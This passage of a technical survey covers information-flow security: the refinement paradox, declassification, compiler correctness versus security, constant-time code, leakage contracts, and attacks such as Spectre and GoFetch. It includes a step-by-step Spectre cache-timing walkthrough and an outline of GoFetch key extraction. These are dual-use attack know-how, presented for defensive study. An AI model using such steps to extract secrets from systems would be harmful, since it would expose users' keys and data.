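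Refinement does not always preserve noninterference. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that can output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, with the choice left unspecified. Both outputs are possible whatever the secret is, so the set of possible outputs doesn't depend on it. But a program that always outputs the secret bit does only what the specification allows, so by the usual rule it is a correct refinement, even though it reveals the secret.

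Researchers call this the refinement paradox. It arises because a specification that leaves a choice open can be read in two ways. Its writer may have meant that an observer should be unable to predict the output, while a programmer may reasonably think that either output will do. An attacker inside the system can also exploit this open choice. *A probabilistic approach to information hiding* describes a "mole" who has access to secrets and passes them to an outsider through an agreed code of actions.

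One remedy is a stricter definition, observational determinism, which requires runs that look alike to the attacker at the start to keep looking alike. Refinement only removes runs, which cannot create a pair that violates this, so it preserves the property. The loose specification would have failed it at the outset because its output can vary. But the definition also rules out some harmless systems, such as one whose scheduler makes visible choices unrelated to any secret.

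Morgan instead restricts refinement. The method keeps track of the "shadow", the set of values the secret could still have, given what the observer has seen, and rules out refinements that would let the observer learn more. If the secret is a bit and the program picks its output arbitrarily from 0 and 1, the shadow remains $\{0,1\}$. If the program outputs the secret, the shadow shrinks to one value, so the method forbids this refinement. *Security Engineering in IIIf, Part II* (Kammüller, 2024) extended Morgan's solution from sequential programs to models of infrastructure with human actors and policies. Compilers raise a similar problem because they also replace one program with another.

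### Permitted channels

Few useful systems can keep their secrets completely separate from what the public sees. Rushby's main example is a device that encrypts messages before they go onto a network. Messages arrive on the "Red" side. Their contents go through an encryption unit, while their headers go through a bypass because the network has to read the addresses in them. The "Black" side reassembles the messages and sends them out.

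Red affects Black, because all the data comes from Red. If the policy forbids Red to interfere with Black, the device cannot do its job, but if the policy permits it, Red could send plaintext straight to Black. The designers want information to pass from Red to Black only through the encryption unit or the bypass. The permission is intransitive, meaning that Red may influence the encryption unit, and the encryption unit may influence Black, but Red may not influence Black directly.

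Haigh and Young found a definition that fits, and Rushby adopted it. The original definition deletes every Red command and requires Black's behaviour to stay the same. The new one deletes a Red command only if no permitted intermediary acts afterwards to pass the information on. If Red submits a message and Black transmits before the encryption unit or bypass has acted, Black must behave as if Red had done nothing, but its behaviour may differ if the encryption unit acts in between.

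Unwinding needs only one change. Step consistency now applies when two states look the same both to $u$ and to whoever issues the command:

$$s \sim_u t \;\wedge\; s \sim_{\text{user}(a)} t \;\Rightarrow\; \text{step}(s,a) \sim_u \text{step}(t,a) .$$

When the encryption unit acts, what Black sees may therefore depend on what the encryption unit saw. seL4's confidentiality theorem includes a similar condition.

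Getting this right took several attempts. Goguen and Meseguer later recognised that their first treatment of such channels was wrong, and Rushby argued that Haigh and Young's unwinding theorem was probably either false or true of very few systems. He had a computer check the proof of the replacement.

Even the corrected definition does not restrict what passes through a permitted channel. A bypass that copied whole messages onto the network would satisfy the definition. Rushby notes that specifying what the encryption unit and the bypass must do is a separate problem.

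### Letting some secrets out

The password checker cannot satisfy noninterference either, because its reply depends on the stored password. The reply has two possible values, so it reveals at most one bit per guess, and usually far less. If all 209 billion passwords are equally likely, a guess reveals about two ten-billionths of a bit on average. If one user in a hundred chooses "password", guessing it reveals about 0.08 bits on average.

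Declassification is the deliberate release of secret information. Sabelfeld and Sands, in *Declassification*, describe a simple way to allow it, which is to compare only those secrets that the attacker is entitled to confuse. Let $s \mathrel{R} s'$ mean that the permitted release would be the same for both secrets. The program must then satisfy

$$s \mathrel{R} s' \;\Rightarrow\; O(p,s) = O(p,s') .$$

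If $R$ relates all secrets to one another, this is ordinary noninterference. If $R$ relates two numbers when both are even or both are odd, the program may reveal only whether the secret is even. The earlier requirement on the password checker has this form, with $R$ relating passwords that would produce the same reply.

This limits what a program releases. Sabelfeld and Sands distinguish that from who controls the release, where in the system it happens, and when. Suppose a shop may log four digits of a customer's card number for each purchase. An attacker who can choose which digits are logged can collect all sixteen in four purchases. An intransitive policy specifies where release may happen. A protocol that reveals information only after payment also has to specify when release may happen.

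People can also combine authorised information to learn something unauthorised. Suppose a company with ten employees publishes their average salary, which is \$50,000. An eleventh person joins, nobody else's pay changes, and the company publishes the new average, \$51,000. Anyone can then work out that the newcomer earns \$61,000. Goguen and Meseguer explicitly left out inferences of this kind.

Allowing for an attacker with unlimited computing power can even weaken the guarantee. Systems often store a hash of a password, a scrambled version that is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Suppose a policy permits release of the hash, and a program publishes the hash followed by the password itself. If every password has a different hash, the program satisfies the condition above, because there are no two different passwords with the same hash to compare. An attacker with unlimited computing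 power could have recovered the password from the hash anyway, but the program also gives real attackers a password that would have been hard for them to recover.

### Who decides how much may leak?

Goguen and Meseguer divided the work of securing a system into four stages: finding out what security a community needs, expressing those needs as formal requirements, modelling the system, and proving that the model meets the requirements. They considered only the proof purely mathematical. They also complained that most work on computer security ignored the social setting in which people use systems.

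$R$ is chosen in the earlier stages. *Relaxing Noninterference*, a set of lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University, describes permitted flows as those "deemed in advance to pose an insignificant threat to security". Someone has to make that judgment, and *Expressing Information Flow Properties*, by Kozyri, Chong and Myers, points to regulations, public pressure and users' expectations as influences on it. These can conflict. The company may want to publish its average salary, but the newcomer loses privacy when it does.

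This decision depends mostly on what owners and users want. Facts about attackers don't determine whether a company should publish salary statistics, or how much inconvenience people will tolerate when they log in. But the decision also requires estimating the harm a release could do, which depends partly on what an attacker already knows.

Suppose the owner of the password checker allows ten guesses before locking an account. If all passwords are equally likely, ten guesses have about a one in 21 billion chance of success. If one user in a hundred chooses "password", guessing that first opens one account in a hundred. The owner therefore needs to know how users choose passwords to set a sensible limit. The owner can avoid predicting the attacker's behaviour by assuming that they will use all ten guesses and try the most popular passwords first. A stricter limit would reduce the risk of a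 break-in but make it easier for a stranger to lock the real user out on purpose, so the owner has to decide which would be worse.

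## Why can a correct compiler produce insecure programs?

A compiler translates a program from a language such as C into instructions for a particular processor. A correct compiler preserves what the program computes, but the usual definition of correctness leaves out some of what attackers can observe and do. A correctly compiled program can therefore be secure in C and insecure as machine code.

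### What CompCert's theorem covers

CompCert, which compiles most of C, was the first realistic compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness. Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, examine what this proof depends on. The theorem is about traces, which are records of the observable events in a run, such as calls to library functions that print text. Let $W \rightsquigarrow t$ mean that program $W$ can produce trace $t$, and let $W{\downarrow}$ be the compiled version of $W$. Then, roughly, for every complete C program $W$ without undefined behaviour and every trace $t$,

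$$W{\downarrow} \rightsquigarrow t \;\Rightarrow\; W \rightsquigarrow t .$$

The compiled program therefore does nothing observable that the C program couldn't have done. seL4's proof similarly shows that the kernel does nothing observable that its specification doesn't allow.

The compiler's correctness theorem guarantees nothing about a run that contains undefined behaviour, and attackers often look for mistakes that cause it. For example, the C standard doesn't define what happens when a program reads past the end of an array, so a compiler may translate such a program into anything.

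The theorem also covers only events that appear in traces. Traces do not include the program's running time or what it leaves in memory, so the compiler can change both.

Finally, the theorem is about a whole program, starting from its main function. The proof originally required CompCert to compile the program as a single module. Version 2.7 extended it to programs whose files are compiled separately and then linked, but the proof still doesn't cover code from other compilers. Suppose a function receives a 32-bit number in a 64-bit register. If CompCert's code relies on the unused half being zero and the other compiler leaves arbitrary bits there, the function can go wrong even if each compiler meets its own specification.

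Small differences like this are one reason seL4's developers didn't use CompCert. Heiser, who led seL4's design, argued that nobody could be certain that the proofs of CompCert and seL4 rest on the same assumptions about what C programs mean. The developers instead compile seL4 with GCC, an ordinary compiler, and have a separate proof about the machine code.

### Testing compilers with random programs

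*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) tested CompCert and ten other compilers. The researchers' tool, Csmith, generated random C programs, each of which printed a number summarising the final values of its variables. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the numbers. If one compiler's number differed from the majority's, that compiler probably had a bug.

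This works only if each program has a single correct result. Csmith therefore had to avoid all 191 kinds of undefined behaviour in the 1999 C standard, and its programs' results could not depend on the 52 things the standard lets the compiler decide. Csmith was a fair test of CompCert because CompCert's theorem also excludes undefined behaviour.

Over three years, the researchers reported more than 325 bugs, including 202 in LLVM and 79 in GCC, two widely used open-source compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

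CompCert's wrong-code bugs were in parts that nobody had verified. Six were in the front end, which reads the C text and works out what it means. One of them affected this function:

```
int bar (unsigned x) {
  return -1 <= (1 && x);
}
```

The expression in brackets is always 0 or 1, so the comparison is true and the function should return 1, but CompCert 1.6 produced code that returned 0. Two other bugs came from the formal model of the PowerPC processor, which omitted the rule that a certain offset must fit into 16 bits. CompCert could therefore generate an instruction that doesn't exist. The assembler (the program that turns textual instructions into binary ones) rejected it, however.

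CompCert's main developer responded partly by verifying more of the front end. Yang and colleagues then tested the version under development in early 2011, using about six years of processor time, and found no case where it generated wrong code. They found many bugs in the other compilers' optimisers but none in CompCert's. This is strong evidence that the proof was worth having.

Monniaux and Boulmé found a similar pattern eleven years later. None of the bugs they reviewed were in verified code, and most were in the last stage, which expands and prints the assembly instructions. A version of CompCert for one processor printed "and" where it should have printed "nand", which inverts every bit of the result. A bug in copying blocks of memory silently led to wrong code on four kinds of processor.

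More worryingly, Monniaux and Boulmé found mistakes in the specification itself. CompCert's model of assembly code lists which registers each operation overwrites, and several of these lists were incomplete. The mistakes seem to have done no harm, because CompCert never kept anything important in the missing registers. But someone could have added a common optimisation that used those registers, proved it correct, and ended up with a compiler that produced wrong code. Monniaux and Boulmé think researchers should put more effort into checking such models against real processors. They also think academics pay too much attention to the logical foundations, where the pair found no bugs that affected CompCert's output.

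Users can respond by using only the proved part of the compiler. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026) describes a control system for nuclear plants that compiles automatically generated C code with CompCert and strictly avoids the compiler's unproved extensions.

### Deleting the line that erases a key

Suppose now that the compiler has no bugs, its models are accurate, and the program has no undefined behaviour. The following function encrypts a message and then erases the key, so that the key won't remain in memory for an attacker to find:

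```
encrypt(message):
    key = read_key()
    result = scramble(message, key)
    key = 0
    return result
```

Nothing reads `key` after the line that sets it to 0. This makes the line a dead store, which compilers often delete because the program computes the same result without it. *The Correctness-Security Gap in Compiler Optimization* (D'Silva, Payer and Song) points out that GCC does this by default when optimisation is on, and that researchers have formally proved the optimisation correct. Without that line, the key stays in memory, and an attacker might find it in a memory dump or by exploiting a bug elsewhere in the application.

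The correctness proof misses this because of its observation function, which defines what an observer can see. An attacker who sees only the compiled function's result cannot tell the two versions apart, but one who also sees the memory it used will find 0 in one version and the key in the other. D'Silva and colleagues define compiler correctness relative to what someone can observe, and note that the literature usually leaves this choice implicit.

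Adding memory to the list of observations would not by itself fix the problem, because in the model of C, a function's local variables and their values cease to exist when the function returns. A real machine leaves the values in place until something overwrites them. D'Silva and colleagues conclude that the proofs model the state of the program but not the state of the underlying machine.

Other optimisations weaken defences against timing attacks. A programmer might write two branches with the same number of multiplications so that an attacker who measures the running time can't tell which one ran. If one branch multiplies only constants, the compiler can calculate the result in advance and remove almost all of that branch's work.

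Undefined behaviour is a different problem, because compilers may optimise as though it never happens. Yang and colleagues mention a case from Native Client, Google's system for confining untrusted code. Routine refactoring introduced a shift of a 32-bit integer by 32 places, which C leaves undefined. This let the compiler turn a safety check into an instruction that did nothing. Here the programmers had made a mistake, unlike in the examples of the key and the balanced branches.

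Programmers can try to protect themselves by marking a variable as "volatile", which tells the compiler to preserve every access to it, or by calling a special function such as Microsoft's `SecureZeroMemory`. But D'Silva and colleagues report that programmers often misuse "volatile" and that compilers sometimes mistranslate it. Turning off all optimisation can make programs about five times slower.

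Another idea is to let the compiler optimise and then check whether it introduced a leak. Deng and Namjoshi (2016) showed that this is hard for dead stores. Checking that a deletion is correct can be done efficiently, in polynomial time, but checking that it is secure is PSPACE-hard even for programs with finitely many states, so there is probably no efficient method, and no method works for every program. They instead designed an optimiser that deletes a store only when it can establish that doing so is safe, so it keeps some stores that it could have deleted harmlessly. They also proved that for several other optimisations, security does follow from correctness.

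### Attackers inside the program

So far the attacker has only watched, but most programs also contain code from many sources, some of which may be hostile or may fall under an attacker's control. *Journey Beyond Full Abstraction* (Abate, Blanco et al., 2018) gives the example of a library for encrypted web connections. Its developers might prove that no program using its functions can obtain the server's private key. But if someone links the library into a large C application, an attacker who takes over that application through a memory bug can read the key from memory. The proof covers only code that follows the rules of the source language, and machine code doesn't have to follow them.

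*Protection in Programming-Language Translations* (Abadi, 1998) gives a subtler example from Java. A Java class can have a private field that classes defined inside it (inner classes) can read but outside classes can't. Java compiles to a simpler language called bytecode, which had no inner classes, so compilers moved the inner class outside and added a method, `get_x`, through which it could still read the field. Other bytecode in the same package (a named group of classes) could then call `get_x` too. No outside class written in Java could read a secret stored in the field, but one written directly in bytecode could.

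Abadi suggested judging such translations by full abstraction. The rest of the program that surrounds a piece of code is called its context. Two pieces of code $P_1$ and $P_2$ are equivalent, written $P_1 \approx P_2$, if they give the same observable results in every context that the language allows. A compiler is fully abstract if, for all $P_1$ and $P_2$,

$$P_1 \approx P_2 \;\Leftrightarrow\; P_1{\downarrow} \approx P_2{\downarrow} .$$

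For security, the important part of full abstraction is that equivalent source programs stay equivalent when compiled. Two copies of the Java object, one with 3 in its private field and one with 5, are equivalent because no Java context can tell them apart. A bytecode context can tell them apart by calling `get_x`, so the translation isn't fully abstract. If it were, programmers could work out what attackers might learn by thinking only about Java.

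As Abadi notes, full abstraction doesn't make an insecure program secure. A Java program that broadcasts its secrets can still do so after compilation to bytecode.

### A fully abstract compiler that leaks

For years researchers mostly defined secure compilation as full abstraction, usually together with correctness. *Secure compilation and hyperproperty preservation* (Patrignani and Garg) showed that a compiler can satisfy both and still leak a secret.

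In one example, the source language has only two values, true and false. Each program stores a secret value and answers a series of inputs. It answers "true" to the first nine, whatever they are, and reveals the secret on the tenth. The policy is that nobody should learn the secret before the tenth input, and every program in the language obeys it.

The compiler represents false as 0 and true as 1, and the compiled program behaves properly when it receives either. But the target language has other numbers too, and if the program receives 2, it reveals the secret.

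The compiler is correct because correctness covers only inputs that have a meaning in the source language, and the input 2 has none. It is also fully abstract, because full abstraction doesn't restrict how the compiled versions of non-equivalent programs may differ. Two programs with different secrets aren't equivalent, since anyone can tell them apart on the tenth input. An attacker can therefore send 2 as the first input and learn the secret, even though the policy protects it until the tenth.

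One fix is to require compiled programs to detect meaningless inputs and stop. Patrignani and Garg proved that a correct compiler with this behaviour preserves a large class of security properties, including noninterference. They believe that many existing fully abstract compilers already qualify.

Full abstraction is also too strong in some ways. It requires the compiler to hide every difference between two equivalent programs, including differences in their code. This can mean padding programs to a fixed size so that an attacker can't recognise them by length. Abate and colleagues argue that hiding differences in code is hopeless if the attacker has a side channel such as a clock, and unnecessary if the goal is only to protect a program's data.

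### Quantifying over every context

Abate and colleagues start instead from the property that a programmer wants to keep. Write $C[P]$ for the program that results from linking $P$ with context $C$. Let $C_S$ stand for contexts in the source language, and $C_T$ for contexts in the target language, such as machine code. A compiler robustly preserves trace properties if, for every trace property $\pi$ and every $P$,

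$$\bigl(\forall C_S\, \forall t.\; C_S[P] \rightsquigarrow t \Rightarrow t \in \pi\bigr) \;\Rightarrow\; \bigl(\forall C_T\, \forall t.\; C_T[P{\downarrow}] \rightsquigarrow t \Rightarrow t \in \pi\bigr) .$$

One test of a compiler's security is whether, when no source code linked with a program $P$ can make it violate a property $\pi$, no machine code linked with the compiled version can either. Patrignani and Garg's compiler fails this test. In the source language, no linked code can make a program answer "false" before the tenth input, but in the target language, linked code can do so by sending 2 to a program whose secret is "false".

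The definition has an equivalent form that doesn't mention properties:

$$\forall P\, \forall C_T\, \forall t.\; C_T[P{\downarrow}] \rightsquigarrow t \;\Rightarrow\; \exists C_S.\; C_S[P] \rightsquigarrow t .$$

For anything an attacker can do at machine level, there must be source code that could do the same. To prove that a compiler is secure in this sense, one shows how to construct that source code from the attack.

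This still isn't enough for confidentiality. Suppose $P$ receives a secret number as input, and an attacker's machine code can read it from memory and print it. In one run the secret is 5 and the attacker prints 5. The definition requires only that some source context could have printed 5, so a context that happens to print 5 without reading the secret is enough. When the secret is 3, the definition allows a different context that happens to print 3.

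Noninterference compares runs, so the same source context must account for all of them. The definition for hyperproperties therefore moves the choice of $C_S$ forward:

$$\forall P\, \forall C_T\, \exists C_S\, \forall t.\; C_T[P{\downarrow}] \rightsquigarrow t \;\Leftrightarrow\; C_S[P] \rightsquigarrow t .$$

A context that always prints 5 no longer works, because it gives the wrong answer when the secret is 3. The compiler now has to stop machine code from reading the secret.

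The double arrow also forbids the compiler from removing any possible behaviour, for example by replacing an unpredictable scheduler with a predictable one. This requirement avoids the refinement paradox but rules out many ordinary optimisations. Abate and colleagues define weaker versions that allow these optimisations and still preserve common forms of noninterference.

Even the strongest of these definitions has been proved achievable, though only for a translation between two very small languages. "Every context" means every context that the model of the target language can express, so a model without a clock again leaves out attackers who measure time.

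### Compilers with security proofs

*SECOMP* (2024) brought this approach to C. It extends CompCert to let programmers divide a program into isolated compartments, which interact only through the procedure calls that their interfaces allow. If one compartment does something undefined, such as writing past the end of an array, SECOMP treats it from then on as though an attacker controlled it. SECOMP's security theorem shows that the damage is limited to what a hostile compartment could do through its permitted interfaces.

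This proof still applies after one part of a program has done something undefined, whereas CompCert's own theorem then guarantees nothing about any part. The proof covers only safety properties, which say that some bad event never happens, so it doesn't establish confidentiality. It also assumes a model of assembly code in which compartments are already isolated. Real processors don't isolate them automatically, so a lower layer that the proof doesn't cover has to enforce the isolation.

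Other projects have focused on side channels. Cryptographers often write "constant-time" code, in which secrets don't affect which branches the program takes or which memory addresses it uses. Mainstream compilers sometimes break this property by introducing new branches. According to Barthe, researchers have proved that a slightly modified CompCert preserves it, as does Jasmin, a verified compiler for cryptographic code. Barthe finds it perhaps surprising that existing verified compilers, which were designed to be correct but not to protect against timing attacks, needed so little change.

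The Jasmin compiler can now also remove leftover secrets by overwriting the stack, the memory that holds local variables, before a sensitive computation returns. The proof assumes a stronger attacker, who sees the contents of the stack when the function ends and would have found the key in the earlier example. Under this new observation function, the deletion in that example is a violation rather than a correct optimisation.

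Proofs can't remove the need to choose that function. *Granite* (2026) presents a method for verifying what processors leak. It proves a great deal of hardware correct, but still lists the functions describing the adversary and its observations among the things users have to trust.

### Knowledge of machines and of programmers

Writing the definitions in this section mainly required knowing the interface between linked pieces of code: machine code can read any memory it can reach, bytecode can call a method that the Java programmer never wrote, and a function expecting 0 or 1 might receive 2. Comparing the inputs that the two languages allow is enough to discover the last of these, without imagining a cunning attacker, because some inputs exist in only one of the languages.

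Recognizing that keys left in memory and branches that take unequal time are security problems also required knowledge of the physical machine, because C doesn't define elapsed time or the contents of memory that a program has finished using. As with seL4's theorems, no knowledge of attackers' motives was needed.

A correct compiler may delete the line `key = 0` because the program's results don't depend on it. The line makes sense only to someone who knows that the key is worth stealing. A programmer can tell the compiler which values are secret, or the compiler can treat every value as secret and erase them all, which takes extra time. Programmers and compiler developers also disagree about what a compiler should guarantee. In *Silent Bugs Matter*, Xu, Lu and colleagues describe compiler developers who expect users to follow the language's rules strictly, and users who wrongly assume that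 the code they wrote is secure.

A prover that knows nothing about minds could plausibly show that one compiler keeps the line that erases the key, that another removes that line, and that both compilers are correct by CompCert's standard. It could also work out from the hardware which compiled program leaves the key in memory. But unless someone specified that the key was secret, all its information would favor the faster program, which doesn't erase the key.

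## How do specifications state what hardware leaks?

An instruction set specifies what each instruction computes but usually leaves its speed to the manufacturer. Someone who wants to prove that a program resists timing attacks therefore can't look up how long the program takes to run. Specifications instead list the things a program does that could affect its timing and require that none of them depend on secrets.

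### The constant-time policy

The usual list contains the direction of each branch, the memory addresses the program reads and writes, and the operands of instructions whose speed depends on their operands, such as division on many chips. (Some versions leave out the operands, as Barthe notes.) The record of these events during a run is called a leakage trace. If $L(p,s)$ is the trace for public input $p$ and secret $s$, a program satisfies the constant-time policy when, for every $p$, $s$ and $s'$,

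$$L(p,s) = L(p,s') .$$

The constant-time property is noninterference with the leakage trace as the observation function. Despite the name, a constant-time program can take longer for some public inputs than for others.

The original password checker violates the policy, because the stored password affects how many times its loop runs. The following version satisfies it:

```
check(guess):
    difference = 0
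    for i from 1 to 8:
        difference = difference OR (guess[i] XOR stored[i])
    return (difference == 0)
```

XOR gives zero only when two letters are the same, and OR preserves any difference found so far. The loop always runs eight times and reads the same addresses in the same order. As long as the compiler generates code for the final comparison without a branch, the trace is the same for every stored password. The reply still depends on the password, but the specification permits that.

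Addresses are on the list because caches can reveal them. Reading from a cache takes a few cycles, while main memory can take hundreds. If a program looks up `table[secret]`, an attacker on the same machine may be able to work out which part of the table is now in the cache. *Foundations of Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts* (Reineke, 2026) gives the example of a cache that stores memory in 32-byte blocks, where an attacker may be able to recover all but the lowest five bits of the address.

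A specification's list of what hardware leaks is only as accurate as its authors' knowledge of processors. According to *Granite*, the verified cryptographic library HACL* assumes that integer multiplication takes constant time, which is false on some Arm and i386 platforms. OpenSSL, another cryptographic library, shipped code that counted as secure under a model that did not account for variable-time arithmetic.

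### Spectre, step by step

In January 2018, researchers disclosed the Spectre attacks, which exploit speculative execution. When a processor reaches a branch and doesn't yet know which path to take, it predicts one and continues executing. If the prediction is wrong, the processor undoes the changes to registers and memory.

The following code checks that `y` is within the bounds of array `A` before reading from it:

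```
if y < size_A:
    x = A[y]
    temp = B[x * 64]
```

Suppose `A` has four entries, numbered 0 to 3, and the byte where `A[6]` would be is a secret with the value 5. An attacker who can choose `y` can proceed as follows.

1. The attacker runs the code many times with valid values of `y`, so the processor starts predicting that the check will pass.
2. The attacker then supplies 6. If `size_A` is not in the cache, the processor has to wait for it, so it predicts that the check will pass and starts on the next lines.
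3. The processor reads the secret 5 from `A[6]`, and then reads `B[320]`, since 5 × 64 = 320. This brings the block of memory containing `B[320]` into the cache.
4. The check fails. The processor discards `x` and `temp` but leaves the block in the cache.
5. The attacker times reads from `B`. The read at 320 is fast and the others are slow, so the secret is 5.

Multiplying by 64 puts each possible value in a different cache block. An attacker who can't read `B` can fill the cache with their own data beforehand and later see which part the processor replaced.

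Before 2018, proofs of the constant-time policy compared the instructions that a program runs according to the instruction set. When `y` is 6, this program only performs the check, so its trace is the same whatever the secret is. A program could therefore satisfy the policy and still leak. The theorems remained true, but their users had also assumed that processors leak nothing beyond the trace, which was false for modern processors.

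### Splitting the work between hardware and software

*Hardware-Software Contracts for Secure Speculation* (Guarnieri, Köpf and colleagues, 2020) made it possible to state and check this assumption. A leakage contract describes what a processor may reveal about the programs it runs. It combines an execution mode, which specifies the instructions to consider, with an observation mode, which specifies what each instruction reveals.

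The sequential execution mode includes only the instructions on the program's correct path. The speculative mode also follows the wrong side of every branch for a limited number of steps before going back. The constant-time observation mode reveals branch directions and memory addresses. The table shows the program's traces under both execution modes when `y` is 6 and the secret is either 5 or 7.

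| Contract | Secret is 5 | Secret is 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | skip the body | skip the body |
| Speculative | enter the body, read A+6, read B+320, go back, skip the body | enter the body, read A+6, read B+448, go back, skip the body |

The program is secure under the sequential contract but not under the speculative one. A programmer can fix this with a speculation barrier, an instruction that makes the processor wait for the result of the check. The speculative trace is then "enter the body, go back, skip the body" for both secrets. Guarnieri and colleagues compiled four small variants of this program with a barrier after every branch, and a checking tool found all four secure under the speculative contract.

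Let $C(p,\sigma)$ be the contract's trace when program $p$ starts in state $\sigma$, and let $H(p,\sigma)$ be what an attacker observes when a particular processor runs it. The processor satisfies the contract if, for all $p$, $\sigma$ and $\sigma'$,

$$C(p,\sigma) = C(p,\sigma') \;\Rightarrow\; H(p,\sigma) = H(p,\sigma') .$$

The program is secure under the contract if $C(p,\sigma) = C(p,\sigma')$ whenever $\sigma$ and $\sigma'$ differ only in their secrets. If the chip also satisfies the contract, changing the secrets never changes what the attacker observes. This lets programmers work without knowing how the chip works, and chip designers without knowing which data is secret.

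$H$ includes the attacker model. Reineke defines an attacker as a function from the processor's internal state to an observation. The function could reveal only the total running time, or the contents of the cache, or whether an instruction finishes in each cycle. Guarnieri and colleagues chose a strong attacker who sees the caches, the predictors and part of the queue of unfinished instructions.

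A contract that allows more leakage gives hardware designers more freedom but leaves programmers with more leaks to guard against. If the contract's trace were empty, every program would be secure, but only a processor with no side channels could satisfy the contract. If the trace exposed everything, every processor would satisfy the contract, but no program could keep a secret under it.

Contracts let researchers compare several proposed hardware defences against Spectre. Some delay only instructions that depend on data read speculatively. If the programmer moves `x = A[y]` above the check, the processor reads the secret non-speculatively and can still leak it through `B`. Guarnieri and colleagues proved, for a simplified processor, that the defences they studied protect data that a program reads only because of a misprediction. This is enough to confine an untrusted web application to its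 own memory if the application also has ordinary bounds checks, but it isn't enough to protect cryptographic keys, because a program has to read a key to use it.

### Checking real processors

Reineke shows how detailed a contract can be with a simple processor that takes 32 cycles to divide, or one cycle if the divisor is 0 or 1. A contract that reveals only the number being divided is wrong, because an attacker can tell a divisor of 0 from a divisor of 42. A contract that reveals the whole divisor is correct but needlessly strict. The most precise contract reveals only whether the divisor is either 0 or 1.

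The tool LeaVe can prove that a processor satisfies a contract, given the processor's design. It searches automatically for invariants relating two runs, and its developers have used it on three small open-source processors. A later tool, LeaSyn, described in *Synthesis of Sound and Precise Leakage Contracts for Open-Source RISC-V Processors* (2025), also constructs the contract, although people still have to suggest what the contract might contain. According to Reineke, current methods can't handle complex commercial processors.

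*Granite* goes further and proves that, on one small processor with branch prediction, interrupts, and input and output, the timing of every cycle depends only on public information and what the contract reveals. Combined with a proof about an encryption program, this gives a single theorem about the program running on the chip. Because the theorem covers everything that affects timing at this level, it also rules out undiscovered timing channels.

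Instruction sets often leave the exact timing of interrupt responses up to the processor, so the proof had to address the refinement paradox. A processor that responded at once only when a secret bit was 1 would be functionally correct but would leak the bit. *Granite* therefore requires such choices to depend only on public information. The processor has a minimal instruction set and runs one thread, and the theorem doesn't cover power consumption, timing differences within a cycle, or physical attacks.

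Outside researchers can't apply these methods to most commercial chips, because the designs are secret, but they can test the chips. *Revizor* (2021) describes a tool that generates small programs and looks for pairs of inputs with the same contract trace. It runs the program on the chip with each input in a pair and compares the side-channel measurements. If these differ, the chip has violated the contract. On Intel processors, the tool found Spectre, other known vulnerabilities and new variants. Later versions found previously unknown speculative leaks in Intel and AMD chips. *Coverage-Guided Pre-Silicon Fuzzing of Open-Source Processors based on Leakage Contracts* (2025) tests open designs before they are manufactured. A chip that passes such tests could still violate the contract on an untested program.

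### A prefetcher that mistakes data for addresses

Even under the speculative contract, a program can load a secret safely as long as it never uses the secret as an address or to decide a branch. Some recent processors violate this assumption.

A prefetcher copies data into the cache before a program requests it, to save time. Ordinary prefetchers look for patterns in the addresses a program uses, while a data memory-dependent prefetcher also looks at the data itself. When an Apple processor with this kind of prefetcher loads a block into its cache, the prefetcher checks whether each 64-bit value in the block looks like a nearby address. If so, it fetches whatever is at that address. The hardware therefore treats data as an address, although the program never does so, even speculatively.

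*GoFetch* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used this to steal keys from constant-time programs. The attacker sends the program an input chosen so that an intermediate value looks like an address only if the attacker has guessed some bits of the key correctly. The attacker then checks the cache to learn whether the prefetcher acted on that value, and moves on to the next bits. The team extracted keys on Apple M1 processors from OpenSSL's Diffie-Hellman key exchange, the Go language's RSA decryption, and two schemes designed to resist quantum computers.

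*SecDMP* (Sprengers, Bognar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Vicarte and colleagues had already warned about such prefetchers after studying an academic design. In 2022, Vicarte's team demonstrated one in the M1, in work known as Augury. But Augury's description of when the prefetcher activates was too narrow to allow attacks on real constant-time cryptography. *GoFetch* showed that any value loaded from memory could be a candidate for activating the prefetcher.

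The contract would still be incomplete if it included "loaded values that look like addresses". Sprengers and colleagues point out that the prefetcher can also examine neighbouring data in the same cache block, data loaded after a misprediction, and data brought in by other prefetching. They show that selectively disabling the prefetcher doesn't stop all these leaks.

The alternative, SecDMP, requires software to mark secrets in memory and prevents the prefetcher from acting on them. A processor with this defence provably leaks nothing beyond what it would leak without the prefetcher. On a research processor, SecDMP slowed benchmarks by 0.36% on average and 3.3% at most. The slowdown seems small, but Apple and Intel would have to change their hardware to adopt SecDMP.

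### What manufacturers promise

Manufacturers have begun to offer limited timing guarantees. When a program switches on Arm's Data-Independent Timing (DIT) mode or Intel's Data Operand Independent Timing (DOIT) mode, the time taken by certain instructions does not depend on the data they process. Processors that support RISC-V's Zkt extension always offer a similar guarantee. The Intel and RISC-V guarantees still allow timing to depend on addresses and on constants written into the instructions.

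These guarantees resemble leakage contracts, but Reineke considers it an open problem to state them precisely as contracts. Removing the protected operands from the leakage trace isn't enough, because the guarantees don't rule out timing differences due to speculation.

*GoFetch* reports that switching on DIT disables the prefetcher on Apple's M3 but not on the M1 or M2, so a cryptographic programmer who follows the advice to switch it on is protected from the prefetcher only on the M3. A developer later found another setting that disables the prefetcher on the two older chips, but as of April 2024 macOS lacked the support needed to use it. Intel's DOIT mode disables a similar prefetcher on its Raptor Lake processors.

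### Time protection for seL4

The constant-time policy protects a secret only if the program that holds the secret follows the policy. It can't stop a Trojan, a program that deliberately leaks a secret, because the Trojan's author has no reason to comply. *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) notes that seL4's existing proofs don't rule out such leaks either.

Suppose a Trojan and a spy take turns on one processor, and the kernel keeps their memory separate. The spy fills the cache with its own data. During its turn, the Trojan reads a lot of memory to send a 1 and little to send a 0. When the spy runs again, it times its own reads, which are slower if the Trojan has pushed the spy's data out of the cache.

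*Time Protection* (2018) proposed that the operating system should prevent programs from leaking information to each other through timing. The kernel divides the large caches outside the processor core by giving each program memory that uses a different part of them. It can't divide the smaller caches and predictors inside the core this way, so it resets them whenever it switches between security domains. The time a reset takes can depend on what the previous program did, so the kernel always waits until a fixed time before starting the next one.

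This doesn't make every program safe. The original password checker would still reply sooner after an early mismatch, because its own algorithm causes the difference in timing. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (Buckley, Sison and colleagues, 2023) treats such differences as the program's responsibility.

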